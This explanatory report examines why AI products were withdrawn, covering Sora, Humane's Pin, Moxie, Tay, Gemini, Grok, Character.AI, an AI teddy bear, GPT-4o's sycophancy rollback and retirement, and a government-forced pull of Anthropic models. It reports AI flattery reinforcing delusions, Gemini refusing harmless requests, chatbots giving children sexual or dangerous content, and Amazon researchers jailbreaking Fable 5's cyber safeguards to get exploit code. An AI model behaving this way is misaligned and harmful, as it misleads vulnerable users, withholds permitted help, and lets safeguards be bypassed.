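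No public evidence connects these complaints to the March 2026 decision. OpenAI's statements refer to computing capacity and priorities. Axios argued that closing Sora would remove "an entire category of copyright and safety exposure" before OpenAI sold shares to the public, and The Decoder listed legal pressure among the likely causes, but both were giving their own analysis. In *The Real Reason OpenAI Shut Sora Down*, Tangermann read the Journal's reporting as showing that neither legal liability nor the size of the bills was the reason. That goes too far, because Jin and Toonkel treat the losses as part of the problem and neither tie the complaints to the closure nor rule them out.

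The complaints may still have mattered indirectly. Checking videos for stolen characters and real people costs money, and a product that brings lawsuits is harder to defend when managers are looking for chips. But when OpenAI closed the Sora app, it also dropped a version it was testing for film studios. That version had added safeguards, and a studio such as Disney would have used it under contract. If copyright and deepfakes had been the main worry, the studio version would have been the obvious part to keep.

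Later events also fit a shortage of capacity better than a judgement that the product was unsafe. Friar said of video products that the decision was "not a 'never'", and in October 2026 The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported that the company planned to bring it back. AI video also remained available elsewhere after the closure. Kling, a Chinese rival, gained 4% in weekly users in the week after the announcement, according to Bloomberg. Sam Gregory, who campaigns against deceptive media, argued in remarks collected by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre that Sora had already made people uncertain about what they were seeing and that the consequences would last "even if the app is gone".

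### Devices that stop working with their makers

When a device depends on a hosted model, it can stop working if the company shuts the model down, whereas people who lost Sora still had working phones. A company that is short of money or selling itself may be unable to give device owners long notice.

The AI Pin was a small computer that clipped to the wearer's clothes and answered spoken questions. Humane, a start-up founded by two former Apple employees, began selling it in April 2024 for $699, plus $24 a month. On 18 February 2025 the computer maker HP agreed to buy Humane's software and patents and hire most of its staff for $116 million, but it did not take on the Pin. Humane told owners that the device would lose its connection to the company's servers ten days later, on 28 February. After that it could no longer make calls, send messages or answer questions, though it could still report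 its battery level. Humane offered refunds only to customers still within its 90-day return period.

A sale may not protect customers, because a company that buys another's assets can usually leave unprofitable products behind. When HP bought Humane's assets, it wanted the technology and the engineers, not the Pin. Humane's monthly fee didn't keep the Pin running either, since a subscription covers the cost of servers and staff only if enough people pay it.

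Embodied, the maker of the Moxie robot, ran out of money. Moxie was a $799 talking robot meant to help children between about five and ten practise social skills, and it relied on a language model in the cloud for its conversations. In December 2024, Embodied announced that an investor had pulled out of a funding round and that the company would have to close. It warned parents that Moxie would stop working and that it could not promise refunds. It also gave them a letter to help explain to their children why Moxie was going away.

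Embodied's engineers, unlike Humane's, then released OpenMoxie, free software that lets an owner run a replacement for the company's server on a home computer. Owners had to install an update on the robot while Embodied's servers were still running, so anyone who heard about it too late could miss the chance. OpenMoxie also needed an OpenAI account to produce the robot's conversation, so owners had to pay for another company's hosted model.

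## When do companies pull a product because it misbehaves or is misused?

Companies sometimes withdraw a product they could afford to keep running, because it has produced something harmful or embarrassing or because people have used it to hurt others. They usually give no notice. They tend to remove only the feature that drew complaints, or block some users, and keep the underlying model in service.

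### Tay, Galactica and a detector of AI text

Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot that talked like a teenager, on Twitter in March 2016. Users found that they could make it repeat whatever they typed, and within hours it was posting racist messages and praise for Hitler. Microsoft took it offline after 16 hours and apologised, blaming a coordinated attack on a weakness it had not foreseen. Tay came back briefly a week later, by accident according to Microsoft, but it misbehaved again and Microsoft took it down for good.

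In November 2022, Meta released a public demo of Galactica, a language model trained on scientific papers. Scientists showed that it wrote fluent articles containing false claims and invented references. Meta closed the demo after three days but let researchers keep downloading the model.

OpenAI's tool for detecting AI-written text lasted much longer, although the company disclosed its faults at the launch in January 2023. In OpenAI's tests, the tool recognised only 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones. If a teacher used it to check 100 essays, ten of them written by AI, it would on average catch two or three of the ten and wrongly flag about eight of the other 90. Roughly three accusations in four would be false. OpenAI withdrew the tool in July 2023, citing its "low rate of accuracy", and has not brought it back.

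### Features that last days or weeks

Google's chatbot Gemini began generating images of people in early February 2024. About three weeks later, users were sharing historically inaccurate pictures, such as Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi uniform, and complaining that Gemini often left white people out. The pictures went viral, and Google switched off images of people on Thursday of that week, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*. Users could still chat with Gemini and generate other pictures.

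In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), a Google senior vice president, attributed the image generation errors to two faults. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people in response to requests such as one for football players, but the tuning didn't account for requests where variety would be wrong, such as those about a particular historical setting. Gemini had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

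The feature returned about six months later with a newer image model, Imagen 3. Paying customers got it first, and only in English, according to Google's *New in Gemini*. Google said it had improved its tests and had people try to provoke bad results. Google would not let Gemini make realistic pictures of identifiable people, or any pictures of children. The long absence and the new model suggest that Google was fixing a real fault, not just waiting for the ridicule to stop.

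In July 2026, Meta withdrew a feature of its image generator Muse Image three days after launching it. Users could name a public Instagram account in a request to Meta's chatbot, which would then use that account's pictures to make new ones. *Meta pulls new AI image feature after days of backlash* (Hays, 2026) reported that Meta had included public accounts by default, so strangers could make fake images of people without their knowledge. According to *Meta Removes Muse AI Instagram Feature After Backlash* (Lindsay, 2026), the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the talent agency CAA objected, as did ordinary users.

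Meta said that the feature had "missed the mark", the same phrase Raghavan had used about Gemini's pictures. But Muse Image had not malfunctioned. In a statement quoted in AdNews' *Meta muzzles Muse* (2026), Meta described the feature as a creative tool that gave people control over how their public content was used. Meta could have kept the feature for people who opted in, but it removed it for everyone and kept the rest of the image generator.

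*Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* (Stan, 2026) adds the example of an AI feature in Google Earth that lasted one day that summer. The ability to remove a feature so quickly limits the damage from a bad launch. It may also make companies less careful, since a mistake leads to a few days of criticism and costs very little money.

### Grok's images of real people

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, acted more slowly over a more serious problem. Around New Year 2026, users of Musk's social network X were asking its chatbot Grok to edit photographs of real women and children so that they appeared in bikinis or undressed. Researchers found that Grok was producing thousands of sexualised images an hour without the subjects' consent, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune.

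On 9 January, xAI limited image generation and editing on X to paying subscribers. DW reported that the aim was to prevent abuse by anonymous users. Someone who has given payment details is easier to trace, so the limit may have deterred some people, but anyone willing to pay could still make abusive images.

Five days later the company announced a block on using Grok to edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported that the block covered all users of X, including subscribers. The next day, however, The Washington Times (2026) cited several reports that the block was not yet working.

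xAI treated newly generated images differently from edited photographs. It stopped Grok on X from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear only in places where such images are illegal. Regulators in several countries were looking into Grok by then, and a block that follows legal borders fits a fear of the law better than a judgement that the images were too harmful to make. But some pictures of people in swimwear are harmless, so a worldwide block would have covered more than the abuse.

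### Gemma and the senator

Google already knew about Gemma's false claims when Senator Marsha Blackburn published her letter in autumn 2025. According to her office, she had questioned a Google representative at a Senate hearing about news articles Gemma had made up that linked her and the conservative activist Robby Starbuck to child abuse. She then found that Gemma also invented links to news articles when asked about her. Google still left the model in AI Studio until her letter appeared.

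Google said it had never meant Gemma to answer consumers' factual questions, according to Android Authority's *Google's AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025). Taking it off a public website may well have spared some people false answers, since a small model like Gemma probably makes up more than Google's largest models do. But Raghavan had written in 2024 that all large language models sometimes get things wrong. Google did not withdraw Gemini for that reason, and Gemma's error differed mainly in whom it was about.

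### Shutting out minors at Character.AI

A company can also keep a product and remove some of its users. Character.AI lets people talk to artificial characters, many created by other users, and it used to admit anyone aged 13 or over. In October 2024 a Florida mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had spent months in intimate conversations with its chatbots. Harrison Dupré (2026) writes in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* that reporters soon afterwards found characters devoted to suicide on the site, one of which discouraged a reporter from calling a crisis line.

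A year after the lawsuit, on 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then, it limited these chats to two hours a day and planned to lower the limit gradually, Fortune (2025) reported. Teenagers could still read their old conversations, and the company planned to let them make videos and stories with the characters instead of chatting.

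Character.AI had about 20 million monthly users, fewer than 10% of whom said they were minors, according to *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*. The restriction therefore affected up to two million people, plus any minors who had claimed to be adults. The company said it would look for those users based on how they used the site and on connected social media accounts.

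Character.AI attributed the decision to news reports and questions from regulators but, as Futurism noted, did not mention the lawsuits. It also cited concerns that open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". If those concerns are right, no filter could make the chats safe for teenagers, which would explain why the company removed those users instead of trying to fix the chatbots. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026.

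### Cutting off the maker of a teddy bear

Kumma, a talking teddy bear made by the Singapore company FoloToy, used OpenAI's GPT-4o by default. On 13 November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published tests of three AI toys for children aged three to twelve. Kumma did worst. It explained how to light a match and described sexual fetishes in detail, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Blocks Toymaker After Its AI Teddy Bear Is Caught*. The next day OpenAI confirmed that it had cut FoloToy off from its models for breaking its rules. FoloToy at first stopped selling only Kumma, then suspended sales of all its toys while it checked them.

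FoloToy put the toys back on sale after little more than a week, saying that it had strengthened their safeguards. The website where owners choose a model for the bear now listed OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1. Landymore inferred in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* that the suspension was over. But Landymore reported in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that OpenAI later told PIRG it had not restored access.

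FoloToy may have been advertising a model it could not use, or it may have opened a new account under another name. Opening one would have been easy. When PIRG's testers signed up as developers with five AI companies, only Anthropic asked what they planned to build. On three of the platforms, the testers then built a chatbot that imitated an AI teddy bear, in less than 15 minutes each time.

OpenAI alone could not have made Kumma safe, even with a ban that FoloToy could not evade, because owners could also run the bear on a Mistral model. With that model, the bear told PIRG's testers where to find knives and pills.

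### When a shop or app store removes the product

Distributors also withdrew AI products in late 2026. In November, Apple removed Talkie, a Chinese-developed chatbot app with 11 million monthly users, from its App Store worldwide. It acted after reports that the app's characters had sent sexual messages to children (Sorace, 2026, *Apple pulls Chinese-developed AI chatbot from App Store*). Removing an app stops new downloads, but people who already have it can normally keep using it.

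After OpenAI cut off FoloToy, Amazon kept selling other teddy bears advertised as using OpenAI's models, as *Amazon Still Selling Multiple OpenAI-Powered Teddy Bears* reported. Amazon has since pulled most of its children's chatbot toys and now requires brands to get approval, and eBay has announced a worldwide ban. Brinsa, in *Your Kid's AI Friend Was Delisted, Not Recalled*, connects these decisions with tests in which the toys' safeguards broke down after 20 to 30 minutes of conversation. Campaigners had asked both companies to warn earlier buyers and offer refunds, but neither company's public statement mentions warnings or refunds.

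A shop can stop selling a whole category of toys without knowing which model each one uses. Unlike the shop, the company whose servers run the model can change a toy that a child already has.

### Who finds the fault?

| Product | Who exposed the fault | Time to removal | What the company removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | Users | 16 hours from launch | The whole chatbot |
| Galactica | Scientists | Three days from launch | The public demo |
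| OpenAI's text detector | OpenAI | Nearly six months from launch | The whole tool |
| Gemini | Users | Three weeks from launch | Images of people |
| Gemma | A senator | Hours from her published letter | Access through AI Studio |
| Kumma | A consumer group | One day from its report | The toymaker's access to OpenAI's models |
| Character.AI | A parent and reporters | 13 months from the first lawsuit | Open-ended chats for minors |
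| Grok | Users and researchers | About two weeks from the first complaints | Editing real people into revealing clothing |
| Muse Image | Users and actors' representatives | Three days from launch | Use of public Instagram accounts |

Outsiders exposed the fault in every case except the text detector. Users also complained publicly about GPT-4o's flattery before OpenAI rolled back the update in April 2025. Companies may often find faults themselves, but the public seldom hears about problems that testers catch before launch or engineers quietly correct afterwards. Well-known withdrawals therefore mostly involve faults that companies missed or tolerated.

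Still, companies could find more of these faults before outsiders do. OpenAI says it runs automated checks for harm to minors on its service, but these did not lead it to cut off FoloToy before PIRG's report. PIRG found the problem by talking to the toy. To test toys this way, a company would first have to ask its customers whether they are building products for children.

Most of the companies left the underlying model available, which can be a proportionate response. A model that is acceptable in an office may be unacceptable in a teddy bear, and withdrawing it everywhere would take it away from customers who had done nothing wrong. But removing only one feature or cutting off one customer can leave the same fault in other products, as may have happened with the other teddy bears on Amazon.

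### Reputation or harm?

How quickly companies act seems to depend more on publicity than on the severity of the harm, which suggests that reputation drives these decisions more than harm does. Google switched off Gemini's images of people within days of being ridiculed for them, although the pictures offended people more than they injured anyone. Character.AI kept open-ended chats available to minors for more than a year after a lawsuit over a death. xAI tried a paywall first, and at the rate researchers had measured, each day of delay could have meant tens of thousands more sexualised images.

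The comparison is imperfect, though, because companies also act faster when they have little to lose by removing a product. Meta lost almost nothing by dropping a three-day-old feature, whereas conversation was Character.AI's main product. Companies also act faster when the fault is easier to establish. Anyone can see that a picture of a Nazi soldier is wrong, but it is much harder to establish what part a chatbot played in a suicide.

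OpenAI's treatment of FoloToy is also open to both readings. *Amazon Still Selling Multiple OpenAI-Powered Teddy Bears* argues that OpenAI was reacting to unflattering headlines, since the company did not appear to be looking for similar toys. A defender of OpenAI could reply that Kumma had by far the weakest safeguards of the toys PIRG tested, and that other toymakers may have followed the rules. But OpenAI would have to check to know whether they had, and it has said that toymakers using its models are responsible for protecting children.

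A company's actions after the headlines fade are better evidence that it cares about harm than its initial response. Google kept Gemini from generating images of people for six months, far longer than it needed to get past the bad press. Character.AI gave up a group of users instead of announcing another filter, though the lawsuits also gave it a financial reason to do so.

Publicity therefore seems to have the most influence on whether and when a company acts, while the kind of fault has more influence on how long the feature stays withdrawn. Concern about publicity and concern about harm often coincide, because a company may first learn of a harm from a news story. They are most likely to diverge when the harm is real but hard to show to others. A student whom OpenAI's detector wrongly flagged had no shocking screenshot to share, and the tool stayed available for nearly six months after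 OpenAI published the error rate.

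## Why was GPT-4o rolled back, retired, restored and retired again?

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and made it ChatGPT's default model. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, calculates that it remained the default for 451 days, longer than any model since ChatGPT's first. OpenAI's posts, interviews with its executives and accounts from its staff give an unusually full record of the commercial, legal and safety motives behind its decisions to withdraw the model, bring it back and withdraw it again.

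### How a flattering update passed its tests

OpenAI regularly retrains the models in ChatGPT without changing their names. In one stage of this training, the model writes answers to a prompt, and OpenAI scores them using several "reward signals", such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. OpenAI then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. For an update in April 2025, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

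People tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new signal based on these ratings and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear). Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately.

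Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's abilities and safety, which mostly went well. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. These users seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers who chatted with the model said it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the A/B test and released the update.

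Accounts differ on how clearly testers warned about sycophancy. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged it and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on more than 40 interviews with current and former staff, reports a more specific warning. Three employees said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy problem.

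The article also reports that people in the A/B test were more likely to come back to ChatGPT each day, a measure of success that OpenAI had come to treat as important. If so, part of the fault probably showed up in the test as an improvement, since some people may have come back because the chatbot flattered them.

### Five days in April

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT's praise was absurd. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI monitored usage and feedback for two days and by Sunday had decided to undo the update.

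Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before each conversation. This was quick because it didn't change the model's weights, but it could only reduce the problem. On Monday, OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new faults. About five days passed between the first users receiving the update and the end of the rollback. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the short explanation OpenAI published that Tuesday.

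In the short post, OpenAI described the model as overly flattering and blamed itself for relying too much on short-term feedback. Three days later it disclosed that the model had also fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, and said such behaviour could raise safety concerns, including for users' mental health. It promised to test for sycophancy and to treat such problems as grounds for blocking a launch. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

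The rollback removed only the worst of GPT-4o's sycophancy. OpenAI restored a version from late March, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that "the last couple of" updates, including that one, were too sycophantic. Going back further would have lost the March version's gains in maths, science and coding. OpenAI therefore withdrew the version that had embarrassed it but left hundreds of millions of people with a default model that was still sycophantic, though less so.

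### Removed and restored in August

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and seven other models from ChatGPT for most consumers. Willison noted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (2025) that OpenAI gave no notice period. Existing conversations opened in the nearest version of GPT-5. Developers could still use GPT-4o through the API.

One angry Reddit post drew 10,000 upvotes, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. On 8 August Altman said OpenAI would bring GPT-4o back for subscribers, and by 12 August it was in the model menu for all paying users. He promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI removed it again.

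A few days later, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told Heath of The Verge in *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what's next* that the removal "definitely wasn't a cost thing". He said OpenAI had wanted to spare ordinary users from choosing between models. His explanation is believable because OpenAI removed eight models at once and, according to Turley, kept the old ones for customers on its $200-a-month plan. But cost did affect which models came back. Altman said that GPT-4.5 would be available only on that plan because it "costs a lot of GPUs" (chips).

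The model's quick return suggests that safety wasn't the deciding reason either, although OpenAI had admitted shortly before the launch that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Turley said he would love to keep GPT-4o around if there was no major reason to retire it.

OpenAI did not restore GPT-4o to free ChatGPT users. Because GPT-4o had been the default for most users, the August removal probably reduced the number of people talking to it far more than its final retirement did.

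### Sending sensitive chats to other models

OpenAI next withdrew GPT-4o, in effect, from the conversations in which it trusted the model least. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published on 2 September, announced that OpenAI would send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, one that works through a problem before answering, whichever model the user had picked. By late September OpenAI was testing the system. In a statement that Willison reproduced, Turley said that the switch applied to single messages and that ChatGPT would name the model if asked. A subscriber who had chosen GPT-4o could therefore get one reply from it and the next from GPT-5.

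The best evidence that GPT-4o was less safe than its replacement comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 answers to difficult messages. They judged that an updated GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o in conversations about severe mental-health symptoms, 42% fewer when users seemed emotionally reliant on the chatbot, and 52% fewer in conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI ran this comparison itself, and the experts agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a separate comparison, by Stanford psychiatrists and the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, also found GPT-5 better at detecting mental-health problems.

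Much of the improvement came after August. On OpenAI's automated test of hard mental-health conversations, the updated GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the August version. By October, OpenAI therefore had a much stronger safety argument for replacing GPT-4o than it had in August, when it first tried to.

OpenAI did not use that argument to retire the model. In October, Turley told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The company's goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Late that month, Altman said at a public question-and-answer session that GPT-4o was causing some users harm "that they really didn't want", but promised that paying adults could keep it for the time being.

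### The retirement of February 2026

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Fifteen days is hard to reconcile with "plenty of notice", and is much shorter than the three months OpenAI had given API developers in November before ending their access to the chat version of the model.

OpenAI gave two main reasons for retiring GPT-4o the second time. It said that it had improved the personality of its newer models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and let users adjust how warm and enthusiastic those models were, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It also said that retiring old models let it concentrate on those that most people used. It did not mention the lawsuits or say that GPT-4o had harmed anyone.

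Other retirements around the same time make this explanation plausible. OpenAI removed GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, o4-mini and the original GPT-5 from ChatGPT on the same day, and none of them had GPT-4o's reputation for harm. It removed GPT-5.1 less than four weeks later, although it had just named that model as one it had improved in response to GPT-4o's admirers. At that pace, OpenAI would probably have retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in 2026 even if nobody had complained about it.

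The Wall Street Journal reported a further reason in an article republished by To Vima. According to people briefed on the decision, OpenAI officials said in internal meetings that they were scrapping GPT-4o partly because the company found it hard to contain the model's potential for harmful outcomes, and that they preferred to move users to safer alternatives. The sources are anonymous, but their account fits Altman's public remarks in October.

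In November 2025, a member of OpenAI's technical staff who posts as "roon" called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned", meaning that it did not reliably behave as its developers intended or in users' interests, and said he hoped it would "die soon". According to VentureBeat, he apologised for the wording but stood by his view that the model tended to reinforce delusions. At least one employee therefore had safety objections to GPT-4o, but this does not show that staff with such objections made the decision to retire it.

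### How many people is 0.1%?

OpenAI did not say how many people the 0.1% represented, and estimates differ because they start from different totals. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, used an estimate of 100 million daily users, which gives 100,000 people. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, and 0.1% of those is 800,000. The Journal wrote that the figure could amount to "hundreds of thousands".

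The lowest estimate is probably too low. OpenAI referred to users choosing the model "each day", so daily users are the natural base, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries put their number in the hundreds of millions. If there were 300 million, 300,000 would have chosen GPT-4o on a given day. More people would have used it at least occasionally, since the count on most days would leave out anyone who opened it only at weekends.

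The 0.1% figure also understates GPT-4o's popularity among people who could use it. By then, only customers paying at least $20 a month could choose it, and they had to select it from a submenu for every new chat. If, for illustration, 5% of ChatGPT users were paying customers, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with access. OpenAI had caused much of the fall in use by taking the model away from free users and making GPT-5 the default.

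Low use can be a sound commercial reason to retire a model, though a somewhat weaker one for GPT-4o than for a model that hardly anyone uses. At $20 a month, 100,000 to 800,000 subscribers pay OpenAI $2 million to $16 million a month. Most of them would probably have kept paying after losing GPT-4o, but OpenAI was risking some of that income. It may have expected to save money by moving them to another model. In November 2025, it charged API customers twice as much per input token for GPT-4o as for GPT-5.1, and the same price per output token. This suggests that GPT-4o was no cheaper to run, though prices are only a rough guide to costs.

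### The lawsuits

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had coached him and isolated him from his family. The suit was the first of its kind against the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Seven more suits followed on 6 November, on behalf of six adults and a teenager. Fortune (2025) reported that the plaintiffs accused OpenAI of knowingly releasing GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. A suit in December concerned a murder-suicide.

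About a week before the February retirement, a California judge ruled that 13 such cases should proceed together. The cases were still at an early stage in August 2026, when the San Francisco court now handling them approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). In October, Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs, announced three more suits against OpenAI.

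Lawyers for the plaintiffs say the lawsuits pushed OpenAI to retire GPT-4o. OpenAI kept the model for five months after the Raine family sued, so the timing neither confirms nor rules this out. Retiring the model could not undo past harm or end existing cases, but it could prevent new ones. A company that keeps selling a model after its chief executive has said it harms some users is also in a weak legal position if someone else is hurt. OpenAI's lawyers therefore had a reason to want GPT-4o retired, whether or not its safety staff wanted the same.

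It is hard to establish how much harm GPT-4o itself caused. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental-health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. A support group, the Human Line Project, told the Journal that most of the 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions it had collected involved GPT-4o. But GPT-4o would probably account for most cases even if it were no worse than other models, because it was the default in the most popular chatbot for over a year. The clinicians' comparison of GPT-4o and GPT-5 is better evidence because it tested both on the same kinds of conversation.

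Some users say the model helped them. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt. Supporters campaigned under the hashtag #keep4o to save the model.

### Was it a safety withdrawal?

The main evidence for calling the February retirement a safety withdrawal is what OpenAI knew and did beforehand. Its experts had found GPT-4o worse than GPT-5 at handling people in distress, and Altman had said publicly that it harmed some users. OpenAI had already tried a milder measure, diverting sensitive messages, but this works only if software can recognise distress from what someone types. The company called detecting possible signs of suicidal thinking an ongoing area of research, and after the Raine lawsuit it acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. If diversion missed too many people in distress, removing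 the model was the obvious next step.

However, OpenAI acted slowly for a company that thought its product was dangerous. It restored GPT-4o in August, defended keeping it in October and then gave users two weeks' notice before retiring it. Some organisations kept limited access until April. OpenAI also waited until it had newer models that fans of GPT-4o might accept, which suggests that it cared at least as much about keeping customers as about protecting them.

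The two weeks' notice is weak evidence, though. A bond that forms over months is a less immediate danger than a model that could help someone attack a power station tomorrow, and the August backlash had shown that some people reacted badly to a sudden removal. A company worried about vulnerable users could reasonably have given them time to adjust. The months of delay before the announcement are harder to explain that way.

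Retiring GPT-4o could not have solved the whole problem either. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people, more than the highest estimate of how many chose GPT-4o each day, so many of them were probably attached to a newer model or to ChatGPT in general.

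Safety and legal concerns probably made OpenAI more eager to remove GPT-4o, while low use and warmer successors determined when it did so. Neither set of reasons was clearly decisive. OpenAI might well have removed GPT-4o without the reports of harm, since it was retiring harmless models at the same time, but it had also kept GPT-4o available for months despite those reports.

### The versions that stayed on sale

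OpenAI's continued sale of GPT-4o to developers looks like the strongest objection to the safety explanation, but its strength depends largely on which version they could buy. Until February 2026, the API offered the chat version under the alias "chatgpt-4o-latest", which OpenAI scheduled to end on 16 February, three days after the retirement from ChatGPT. The snapshots that stayed on sale date from August and November 2024, before the March and April 2025 updates that Altman called too sycophantic. Wu notes that OpenAI never released a fixed snapshot of the later version. OpenAI will shut down the remaining snapshots in January 2027.

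Continued API access to other versions of GPT-4o doesn't show that OpenAI considered the ChatGPT version harmless, because OpenAI withdrew that version, chatgpt-4o-latest, from developers in the same week it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The withdrawal doesn't show that OpenAI considered it harmful either. OpenAI had told developers in November that chatgpt-4o-latest would end, before it announced any plan to remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and VentureBeat reported that few developers used the model compared with GPT-5.1. Once ChatGPT stopped using it, OpenAI would have had to run it for those few developers alone.

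The continued sales do show that OpenAI did not consider every version of GPT-4o too dangerous to supply. But the older snapshots may have the same problem, since plaintiffs in the lawsuits criticise the model from its release in May 2024 onwards. Developers can also build companion chatbots on them, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that some users were already trying to recreate GPT-4o through the API. A home-made version would not automatically have ChatGPT's break reminders, parental controls or diversion of sensitive messages. Far fewer people would build one than had used GPT-4o in ChatGPT, but they are likely to be among those most attached to it.

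## When can a government force a withdrawal?

On 12 June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after their release. This was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model (one of the most capable available), according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for business customers by the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

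Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to a small group of trusted organisations that use it to find and repair software flaws. It sold Fable 5 to the public with classifiers (smaller AI systems that check requests and answers) to block help with cyberattacks. A jailbreak of Fable 5 could therefore, in principle, give any customer the hacking abilities that Anthropic had reserved for those organisations.

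### Eighteen days without Fable

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government several times that Fable was coming, and officials did not object. On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies also called the administration that night or the next morning. At 1 p.m. on Friday, the source said, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing an unexplained "national security threat". Anthropic kept the models running. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from the Commerce Department, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

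The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, but it did not order a shutdown. The requirement covered nearly everyone outside the United States, as well as foreign nationals living in the country without permanent residence, including some of Anthropic's own staff. Americans could legally have kept using both models. But the order took effect at once, and the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it disabled both models for everyone.

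Blocking users by location would not have been enough, because it would have let through foreign nationals in the United States and shut out Americans abroad. Business customers made the problem harder, because an API request identifies the company's account but not the person who typed the question. Greenberg Traurig warned customers that the controls could also cover requests from their internal tools and automated agents if foreign employees used them.

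On 26 June the Commerce Department let "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff use Mythos 5 again, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable on 30 June. Fable went back on sale worldwide on 1 July, after being unavailable for more than five times as long as it had been on sale.

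The order also took Fable away from countries whose governments had no say in it. British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using it (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that others can unplug infrastructure they control.

### How strong was the evidence?

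Amazon's researchers got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Neither side disputes this, but they disagree about whether it gave anyone a dangerous ability they didn't already have.

To answer that question, Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. It reported that many less capable ones found the same flaws, and that all eight it tried on the exploit could produce the same demonstration. The eight included Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the previous year, and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model. If that is right, shutting down Fable could not keep this particular ability from attackers.

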